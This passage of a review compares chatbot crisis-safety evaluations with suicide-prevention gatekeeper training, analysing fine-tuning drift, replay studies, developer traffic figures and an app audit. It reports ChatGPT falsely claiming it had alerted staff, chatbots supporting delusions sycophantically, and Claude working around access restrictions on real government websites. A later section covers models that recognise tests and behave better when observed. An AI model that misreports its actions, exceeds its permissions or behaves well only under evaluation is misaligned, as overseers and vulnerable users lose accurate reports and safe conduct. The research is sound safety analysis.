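Later work by members of the same Canadian group had more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) retrained four models on five harmless datasets, with several settings for each, and counted harmful replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the training data and then improved. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before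 retraining, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Only Llama 3.2 1B became more harmful on average.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Llama 3.2 1B became less safe in both studies. The studies otherwise tested different models, and they defined failure differently. SORRY-Bench's evaluator checks whether a model complied, while the later study mainly used Llama Guard, which detects harmful replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two evaluators could lead to different conclusions about the same retrained models. A reply can comply with an unsafe instruction without being harmful, as Fraser and colleagues saw with one request for hate speech.

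Some of the apparent loss of safety was a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model often answered safety prompts with a single letter. The evaluator, Llama Guard, classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no dangerous information. The retraining had damaged the model's ability to answer, and the evaluation counted this as a loss of safety. Such a reply would still fail a suicidal user, but a method for restoring refusals would not fix it.

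In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) try to make the results less dependent on one benchmark. Their software, SafeTune, averages refusal rates from seven benchmarks and reports the model's other abilities alongside. It also checks separately whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect average. SafeTune can then apply different repairs, such as editing the model's parameters or repeating the retraining with constraints that protect its safeguards.

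Averaging seven measures of refusal reduces the influence of any one benchmark, but it still cannot show whether a model helps a suicidal user who asks for nothing harmful. The Canadian studies show that harmless retraining can change answers to single prompts, but neither tested conversations, so they don't show whether behaviour in conversation changes more or less than those answers do.

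## Evidence from real use

None of the training experiments involved a person in crisis. The evidence from real use comes from transcripts that users donated, developers' estimates about their own traffic, an audit of one mental-health app, and individual cases. Only OpenAI has published figures showing how much the same round of changes improved both test answers and replies to ordinary users. In two of the three areas it measured, failures fell more on the tests than in replies to users.

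### Replaying conversations that went wrong

The conversations in *DelusionEval* come from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, connected with using chatbots. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, some of these people lost relationships and careers, and one died by suicide. Their transcripts contain 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o wrote about nine-tenths of the chatbot messages. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the chatbot behaved badly or, for a few behaviours, well.

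As in Anthropic's replay tests, other models then continue these conversations. Each model answers every user message in a stretch, but the researchers put the original chatbot's reply back before the next message, so a better answer never changes what comes next. GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows one of 16 behaviours. On an earlier set of messages, this method agreed with human judgments 78% of the time.

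The table shows how often replies displayed four kinds of harmful behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 | Worst model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting delusions | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% | 70.0% (Grok 4.20) |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% | 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Acting as a friend or partner | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% | 53.4% (Grok 4.20) |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% | 11.6% (Grok 4.20) |

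Every model did better than the original replies on all four, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies. Much of the apparent progress must therefore come from the method.

The main reason is that the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong. If a chatbot gives a bad reply half the time, by chance, and a researcher keeps only the bad replies, the resulting set has a 100% failure rate. When the same chatbot answers the same messages again, it fails 50% of the time, although it has not improved.

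GPT-4o's second attempt is therefore a fairer baseline than the original transcripts. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5.4 still showed more than two-thirds less support for delusions, but Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) did worse than GPT-4o, a much older model. Even this baseline is somewhat biased against GPT-4o, because the researchers mostly chose conversations in which it had failed.

Missing context may also explain why GPT-4o did better the second time. The replay leaves out ChatGPT's standing instructions and anything it remembered from the user's other conversations. If a chatbot had spent weeks telling someone they had made a great discovery, its memory of those chats could make it more likely to agree again. The replay would then understate the risk to real users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* supports the general concern, since the same models behaved very differently in the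 ChatGPT interface and in the developer interface, which most automated tests use.

The published figures can't separate the effects of selection and missing context. Researchers could separate them by choosing conversations based only on what the user wrote, then running GPT-4o on them again. Any remaining difference from the original replies would have to come from something other than selection, such as memory or instructions.

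Newer models also varied widely in how often they tried to prevent harm. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, did so in only 5.0%, although it supported delusions less often than GPT-5.4. As on DistressBench, models that avoided harmful content did not necessarily give active help.

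When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies. That share rose to 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 preceding messages. Some of these replies may have been reasonable, because a model that has just discouraged self-harm doesn't need to do so again in every message.

Each extra 100 messages of context raised the chatbot's support for delusions by about 4 percentage points and lowered its discouragement of harm by about 4, even after the researchers controlled for how often it had already behaved in the same way. This is some evidence that length matters beyond the effect of the chatbot's earlier mistakes. But the extra messages also contained more of the user's story, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of content.

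The study included only 18 people, so the results may not apply to other users. Some contributed 3 of the selected stretches and others as many as 99, though leaving out any one person did not reverse the main comparisons between models. Anonymisation may also have affected the replies, because the software replaced names with invented full names, sometimes adding professional titles. These look odd in a casual chat and could lead a model to treat the chat as a test. OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, in which OpenAI's newer models did well and Google's often did not.

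### OpenAI's tests and its traffic

OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. The company had little reason to invent this weakness, so the statement is good evidence that the failure occurred, though OpenAI gave no indication of how often.

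Two months later, OpenAI published figures for an update to GPT-5. The test scores in the table come from automatically graded sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The last column gives the company's estimate for real traffic.

| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Test replies that met OpenAI's guidelines | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
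| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77→91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 27→92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50→97% | 94% | about 80% |

Test results improved more than the traffic figures in every area except suicide and self-harm. For every 100 failures related to psychosis or mania before the update, about 11 remained on the test and 35 in traffic. For emotional reliance, 6 remained on the test and 20 in traffic. Comparing log-odds leads to the same conclusion for these two areas, unless nearly all the replies in traffic were failing before the update.

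This resembles the gatekeeper finding, but it could also result from how OpenAI measured failures. If the company chose its difficult test cases because the earlier GPT-5 had failed on them, the next model would have looked better partly by chance, as GPT-4o did in *DelusionEval*.

Grading mistakes could have the opposite effect on the traffic figure. Suppose the true failure rate in traffic fell by 89%, from 5% to 0.55%, but the grader wrongly failed another 2% of replies in both measurements. The measured rate would fall from 7% to 2.55%, a drop of only 64%. The same mistakes would hardly affect a test on which 73% of replies had failed at the start. A 2% error rate could therefore account for the whole difference in the psychosis figures.

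Clinicians found less improvement than the automated test measured. On hard conversations about psychosis and other mental-health problems, they found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. The automated test showed an 89% fall compared with the previous GPT-5, which OpenAI had already described as over 25% better than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. The clinicians' figure should have been the larger one, because they compared the updated model with the weaker GPT-4o. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the clinicians may have read different conversations and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the automated scores. For suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o.

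Model behaviour in real use is hard to measure because conversations involving suicide risk are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In 10,000 messages, a hypothetical detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 4.5 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Most of the conversations the company then graded would involve nobody at risk.

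The estimate also leaves out conversations that the detector misses. These may include ChatGPT's worst replies, because a hint of suicide that is too subtle for the detector may also be too subtle for ChatGPT.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. This was another test-set result, based on realistic scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail. *It is the journey not the destination* describes a graph from the same month, covering 40 turns, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version remained more stable. The update therefore seems to have reduced the weakness OpenAI had acknowledged, at least when users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide.

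Newer announcements include little data from real use. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% when the warning signs were in a user's earlier chats. That result came from internal tests of its safety summaries, which give ChatGPT context from those chats. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some may have misstated what the user had said.

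According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI has since reported making over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no breakdown. In August 2025 its policy was to refer only threats to other people, because it considered conversations about self-harm too private. Nobody can tell whether 200 is many or few without knowing how many users posed a serious threat.

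Features outside the model can also fail in ways that a test of its replies would miss. OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. When the feature arrived, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up could be difficult for someone in crisis. Chakarian (2026) covered a report in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that warnings about at-risk teenagers had not reached their parents.

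### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Failures can also be rarer in real use than on tests. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) drew this conclusion in *Beyond Simulations* about Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, so they had an interest in a good result.

They first gave Ash and three versions of GPT-5 four published sets of test prompts. The results depended heavily on the set. On one, GPT-5.2 gave safe replies to every clearly unsafe request about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. On another, it gave harmful replies to 29% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 0.4% for Ash. After a follow-up message meant to weaken the safeguards, Ash's rate of harmful replies rose to 10%.

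The researchers then examined real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Ash has a separate classifier that displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects signs of suicide or self-harm. To find cases the classifier had missed, the researchers used a language model to check every conversation four times. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but the classifier had not.

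| Step | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 576 (in at least one of four readings) | 224 (in at least three of four) |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report them as 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those the language model flagged. The first figure is a weak measure of how Ash handles a crisis, because most of the 20,000 conversations contained no crisis. Ash's conversational model failed to give resources in three of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, or 3.8%. If all 456 conversations that the classifier caught were genuine, the whole system failed in about 0.6%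 of cases.

That rate is still low, but the true rate could be higher because psychologists saw none of the 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged. If one in a thousand of those contained a missed crisis, there would be 19 more failures. The researchers also sent fewer borderline cases for review in December, which may partly explain why they found no failures that month.

The tests and the audit measured different things, so the audit doesn't show that tests exaggerate the danger. Most of the tests checked for harmful content, while the audit checked for missing crisis resources. A harmful reply could have passed the audit if it included a helpline number. The researchers also tested Ash's conversational model alone but audited it together with its classifier. They compare the audit with test failure rates for Ash of 0.4% to 11.3% on suicide and self-harm. The 11.3%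 is how often the model directly answered a set of 30 questions about suicide, some of which were harmless requests for statistics.

Real conversations revealed situations that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had created a private code of shapes and colours to represent self-harm and the strength of the urge. The classifier missed later messages written only in this code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

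In one of the three failures, Ash helped a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a helpline number. The user later left a comment thanking Ash and saying the urge had gone. The audit counted this conversation as a failure, but would have counted a helpline banner as a success even if the user had ignored it.

### Typical conversations and the worst ones

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations. In 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, people sought advice, counselling or companionship. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users' language became slightly more positive between the first three messages and the last three.

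This suggests that the typical conversation does not spiral downwards, but an average can hide a small group whose conversations do. On Anthropic's scale from −1 to 1, if 99 users each became more positive by 0.05 and one became more negative by a full point, the average would still rise by about 0.04. People also tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later, which would raise the score even if they felt no better. Anthropic did not examine delusions or extreme patterns of use.

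NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one person in that small group, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how serious her situation was. ChatGPT's reply suggesting the 988 crisis line would have passed a benchmark that checks for one, but nobody knows whether she contacted the line.

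Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. That may be true, but the transcript alone can't establish it, because without the chatbot she might have told nobody.

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked for the conversation to be reported, ChatGPT told him that it had alerted OpenAI's staff, which it had no ability to do. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript, so software could have detected the problem. This doesn't show whether OpenAI was running those tools on the conversation at the time.

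Some lawsuits contain allegations of similar failures. Moore et al. (2026) mention seven filed against OpenAI in November 2025, in which the alleged harms include dependency, delusions and suicide. These are one side's claims, and a court may reject them. A transcript can prove that a failure occurred, but lawsuits cannot show how common such failures are, because families are far more likely to sue after a death than after a helpful conversation.

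### Actions on real websites

Models that can use the web may also do harm through their actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the impact of the cases it had found to be minimal and notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations.

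These cases show that a model can misbehave in ways that a test of its written answers would never detect. They occurred in Anthropic's own evaluations and internal work, so they do not show how Claude behaves for customers. The report groups the cases by type but omits the number of tasks in which Claude could have done the same thing and did not, so it provides no failure rate.

### What nobody outside the companies can measure

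The most basic missing figure is how many crisis conversations go wrong. OpenAI has reported that its October 2025 update reduced poor responses by 65%, but it has not published the rate before the update. NPR applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to 900 million weekly users and estimated that about 1.35 million people express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT each week. If ChatGPT responded poorly to 10% of them before the update, about 47,000 people a week would still get a poor response after it. If the earlier rate was 1%, about 4,700 would.

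There is even less information about what users did next. Gatekeeper researchers can compare suicide rates between counties with and without training, or count students who visit a mental-health centre. No study of chatbots has connected conversations to outcomes in this way. A transcript ends when the user stops typing, so it doesn't show whether they then called a helpline, went to sleep or attempted suicide.

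*It is the journey not the destination* proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel of their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, and asking them later how they slept. It also proposes that patients donate their transcripts and allow researchers to link them to health records, such as records of hospital admissions and self-harm. Donated transcripts would still over-represent people who became ill, so researchers would need conversations from other users for comparison.

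Developers hold those conversations, and privacy is a good reason not to release them freely. Developers also have limited staff to review them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to check.

OpenAI could answer part of the question without publishing any conversations. Independent clinicians could review random samples of conversations from before and after an update, in a secure setting and without knowing which version of the model had replied. The samples would need to include conversations that the company's detector had not flagged. OpenAI could then publish the failure rate from each sample and the test scores for the same two versions, which are the four numbers needed to calculate the gap in gain.

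## Explanations of the gap in people and in models

Failure rates from before and after an update would show whether a model has a gap in gain, but not what caused it. The right remedy depends on the cause. A longer course might help gatekeepers who don't know what to say, but it won't help much if they hardly ever meet anyone at risk. Similarly, adding long conversations to a model's training won't solve the problem if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

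### From intention to action

Researchers usually explain gatekeepers' behaviour with the theory of planned behaviour, in which three things shape a person's intention to act, and that intention leads to action. *Gatekeeper competencies for suicide prevention among Korean social work students* defines the three as attitudes (whether the person thinks well or badly of the action), subjective norms (the social pressure they feel to do it) and perceived behavioural control (how easy or hard they expect it to be). A teacher who believes that asking about suicide helps, that colleagues expect it and that the conversation is manageable will probably intend to ask.

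Gatekeeper courses work mainly on attitudes and perceived control, so a teacher could finish one convinced and confident, then return to a school where everyone leaves suicide prevention to the counsellor. Spafford notes that gatekeeper studies have seldom measured such norms, and Plöderl and colleagues did not measure them in Austria either.

Norms can't easily explain the main gap, though. In this theory, norms affect behaviour through intention, but in Spafford's averages much of the effect of training disappears between intending to help and helping.

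The theory does not predict equal gains, however. In its simplest form,

behaviour gain = *b* × intention gain,

where *b* is the number of standard deviations by which behaviour rises when intention rises by one. Spafford's averages for the first six months, 0.78 for intention and 0.33 for behaviour, give a *b* of about 0.42. For the online trainees of Lancaster and colleagues, who reported both outcomes, it is about 0.27. A value below 1 is normal, because action also depends on things other than intention, such as whether the trainee meets anyone at risk.

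In one study of Aboriginal Australians, intention fell by 0.22 standard deviations after a course. Spafford suggests that mistrust of mental-health professionals and a belief that suicide is an individual's right may have contributed. Both could make a referral seem less desirable. But the participants also started with strong intentions, which left little room for improvement.

Plöderl and colleagues consider their results consistent with the theory, but they had no control group and so could not test it. A proper test would compare courses that differ in only one respect. For example, head teachers could tell half of the trained staff that the school expects them to ask about suicide.

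### Practice, memory and fear

If lack of practice causes the gap, trainees should know what to do but struggle to do it. Some of the Dutch trainees fit this description. Von Spreckelsen and colleagues analysed written accounts from 239 trainees who had talked with a young person about suicide or helped one find support. About three quarters described using their skills successfully. Another 13% described difficulties, especially with young people who had attempted suicide or felt suicidal for a long time, and one trainee wrote that real conversations were much more intense than those in the course. Practice may help with these difficulties, but in trials rehearsal improved some skills without increasing referrals.

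Trainees also forget. In the three months after the Dutch course, professionals' ratings of their own knowledge fell by 0.78 standard deviations and their confidence by 0.25.

Trainees keep much of their knowledge, so forgetting facts can't explain why their behaviour improves so little. Conversation skills may fade faster, as they did in the New York role-plays. If so, trainees would help more people in the first weeks after a course than later. Most studies count actions over several months, which would hide such an early rise.

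Fear could also stop someone who knows what to say from saying it. Spafford mentions stigma around mental illness, fear of making a person's distress worse and uncertainty about how to raise the subject. Courses seem to ease this fear for some people. In the Dutch accounts, 16% described feeling calmer or more at ease when talking about suicide, and one trainee was less afraid of doing it "wrong".

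When 63 Dutch trainees gave reasons for not acting, they typically wrote that the young person already had support, that someone else had stepped in, or that the young person felt no need to talk or get help. Fear was not among the common reasons, but this is weak evidence against it as the main cause, since it is easier to write that nobody needed help than to admit to being afraid.

Some obstacles are outside the gatekeeper's control. About 30% of the accounts described problems finding help, including long waiting lists, and 13% described resistance from the young person, for example to telling their parents. A course can prepare gatekeepers for both problems, but it can't shorten waiting lists.

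### Few chances to act

If a lack of opportunities causes the gap, training should change behaviour most among people who often meet someone at risk. The results from crisis-line counsellors and from the Georgia staff who already asked about suicide fit this prediction. The Dutch results also fit, because relatives, friends and other private participants were more likely than professionals to have talked with a young person about suicide. Many of these private participants had probably enrolled because they were worried about someone they knew.

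A lack of opportunities to act does not fully explain two results. Maryland teachers did not approach a larger share of the students who worried them, although this measure accounts for differences in opportunity. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* also describes a controlled trial by Reis and Cornell in which staff trained in QPR questioned and referred fewer students than untrained staff did. A lack of opportunities can hide an improvement, but if both groups had similar opportunities, it can't explain why the trained staff did less. The trained staff may have become better at judging which students needed questioning, or they may have met fewer students at risk.

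Having few chances to act is probably a major reason why the behaviour effects look small, especially for teachers and friends, but it is not the only reason.

### Training examples and rewards

Models have many opportunities to apply their training, so a gap in their behaviour needs other explanations. One is that their training examples are much shorter than real conversations. Hu and colleagues list two safety datasets for models that read images and text, with about 30,000 and 101,000 examples, all of them single-turn. Three multi-turn datasets in their comparison average four turns, and their own conversations average six or seven. By contrast, Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words.

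If this explanation is right, training on single messages will mostly improve replies to single messages, and adding conversations will narrow the gap. The experiments by Hu and colleagues mostly support this, although one single-message method, SaFeR-VLM, was an exception. Training can also differ from use in the type of task, and safety training on ordinary chats sometimes left misbehaviour in agent tasks almost unchanged. Outsiders can't check how well differences in length explain failures in ChatGPT or Claude without knowing how long the examples used in their safety training are.

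Another possible cause is a reward that favours avoiding harm over giving help. If the reward is only a safety score, a bare refusal and a warm reply with a crisis line can both get the maximum score, so training does not favour the warm reply. OpenAI's formula for GPT-5 avoids this by also counting helpfulness.

A model trained mainly on the first kind of reward should be much better at avoiding harm than at helping, which is what DistressBench found. But avoiding harm may just be easier, since even an empty reply does it. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two identical copies of a model, one with each kind of reward, and test both on DistressBench.

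Training that reduces one fault can also make another more common. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Either kind of reply could harm a person in crisis.

An older explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found this pattern by comparing models before and after safety training. Once a reply opened with a refusal, the rest usually continued it. Even models without safety training became much safer when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal. Training models on replies that started harmfully and then became safe extended the protection further into the reply.

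This finding may no longer describe current models. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 is based on the whole final reply, and many models now reason before they answer. If the problem persists, some replies should begin with concern and then become unsafe. The farewell notes in Transluce's study fit this pattern, but the models may have missed that the users were writing about themselves. The explanation also accounts less well for harm that builds up over many messages, because the model can start well in each new reply.

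### What builds up during a conversation

A model's initial training teaches it to continue text plausibly. If the text so far contains fifty replies agreeing that reality is a simulation, another agreement is a plausible continuation. This tendency towards consistency should also make safer replies early in a conversation lead to safer ones later, as happened when the SIM-VAIL researchers replaced a single concerning reply. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective after the same conversation history that made GPT-4o less safe, so developers can apparently train models to resist this tendency.

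A model's standing instructions may also have less influence as the conversation grows. Instructions of 500 words make up half of the text after a 500-word conversation, but only about 2% after one of 22,000 words, the length of the conversation with Lee. This share does not measure the instructions' influence, because models don't give every word equal weight. If the instructions do lose influence, repeating them should help, as it did in the study by Kalinich and colleagues. Repetition recovered only part of the loss, so weakened instructions are probably not the only cause.

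### Whether models can tell a test from real use

All of these explanations assume that a model treats a test like a real conversation. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them, even if it was trained on many long examples.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

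The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each developer of closed models scored higher than its predecessors. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. They also partly reflect writing style. About 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations came from which model wrote the replies, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most realistic.

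Smaller open-weight models did less well at recognising tests in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Of 37 models, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Many of the models seemed to recognise the format of a benchmark rather than its purpose. On prompts whose format did not reveal their purpose, the best score was 0.622, and one model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. If these models do rely on format, they may recognise a crisis test made of natural messages less easily than a set of multiple-choice questions.

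Training seems to improve this ability. Nayan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for the distinction in the internal activity of six open-weight models. In the two Olmo models, which they could examine at each stage of training, the distinction was present after initial training, became clearer during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Neither study isolated the effect of safety examples.

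Models rarely mention that they suspect a test. On 1,000 questions about honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal that Heidari and colleagues measured barely predicted which replies would show it. Some closed models mention it more often. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, against 1% to 3% for earlier models. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests.

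To tell whether a model is more likely to treat a conversation as a test when it is one, researchers also need to measure how often it does so with real users. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two for a model called Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in real traffic as in safety tests, except in tests designed to get past its safeguards.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

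A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the introduction mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If models were behaving well only for graders, calling the situation real should not have lowered compliance. Both introductions may have just made the models more careful. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one.

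Anthropic tested the effect more directly by weakening internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of them linked to fake or suspicious content. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn explains that weakening some of these signals made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes more misaligned actions in some cases. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar result for covert actions, which became more common when researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested. These results are the best evidence that test recognition can make a model look safer than it is, but weakening an internal signal may also change the model in other ways.

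Other experiments found little effect. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that adding remarks about being tested to the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removing them, changed the models' answers only slightly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

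The disagreement remains even among open-weight models. Bharadwaj summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Models might also recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely even when they don't mention a test.

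Recognising a test can even make a model look less safe than it is. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of ability rather than a test of limits. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also describes models that comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

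A simple formula shows how much recognition could inflate a test score. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *q*ₜ of test conversations and *q*ᵣ of real ones. It behaves well with probability *a* when it suspects a test and *b* when it does not. If the conversations are otherwise alike, then

inflation = (*q*ₜ − *q*ᵣ) × (*a* − *b*).

In Nayan and colleagues' study, mentioning a grader lowered harmful compliance by an average of 4.8 points. If *a* − *b* were also 4.8 points, even a model that recognised every test and never mistook a real user for a test would gain only 4.8 points. Some models could gain much more, since they reacted far more strongly than average.

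Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41 points lower in multi-turn conversations than on single messages. Test recognition is unlikely to be the main cause of this gap. An inflation of 4.8 points is too small to explain it, and both scores came from tests. Newer Claude models recognise tests better, yet the gap shrank in Opus 4.5. Test recognition could still make both scores too high, and none of these experiments measured its effect on replies to suicidal users.

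### Gatekeepers who know they are being assessed

Gatekeepers know they are being tested when they fill in a questionnaire or talk to an actor, so they may try harder. Psychologists call a change in behaviour under observation the Hawthorne effect.

Gatekeepers know they are being tested both before and after the course, so much of the effect of knowing this cancels out when researchers calculate the gain. The main exception is that a course teaches trainees which answers the assessor wants, which can inflate their self-reports.

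The effect may not cancel out for models, because training can make them better at recognising tests. Suppose recognising a test makes a model 5 percentage points more likely to behave well, and training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80%. Its test score would rise by 3 points even if its replies to real users did not improve. The gain on the test would then truly exceed the gain in deployment, which has no close counterpart among gatekeepers.

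### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for the analogy is that both people and models can learn to pass a test that measures the wrong skill. Gatekeepers answer questions about warning signs, but at work they first have to notice that a pupil is in trouble. Models can rate replies to a suicidal patient as well as experts do, but still omit the crisis line from their own. Three of the training methods that Hu and colleagues tested produced a gap in gain in models, where fear, waiting lists and a shortage of practice cases could not have caused it. A mismatch between training and use is therefore enough to create a gap, and gatekeeper courses have the same mismatch.

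The best argument against comparing gatekeepers with models is that several likely causes of the gap in people do not apply to models. A widely used chatbot has many chances to act. Its parameters also stay the same between conversations, so it doesn't forget its training as a gatekeeper may, although its instructions may have less effect as a long chat goes on. Each gatekeeper has to learn separately, whereas a developer's change to a model can correct a fault, or introduce one, for every user at once.

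Developers can also measure a model's behaviour far more precisely than researchers can measure gatekeepers' behaviour. If a model fails in 2% of 1,000 independent test conversations, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way. The Quebec researchers had only 36 people who had received help to study in the six months after the course.

Running more simulated conversations does not make them more realistic, however. Belli and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for realistic simulated users. Therapy transcripts are a poor one, because people usually write to chatbots more directly than they speak to a therapist. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated how openly simulated users disclosed their risk, and fewer than half of the ratings exactly matched the intended level. At-risk users who disclose little are the hardest to recognise,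 so if simulated users reveal more than intended, even a test with thousands of conversations could overstate how well a model detects risk.

The analogy is therefore a good reason to test models in realistic conversations as well as on written cases. But we can't reliably use it to predict the size of the gap in models, because much of the gap in gatekeepers may come from having few opportunities to use their training, a limit that models do not share.
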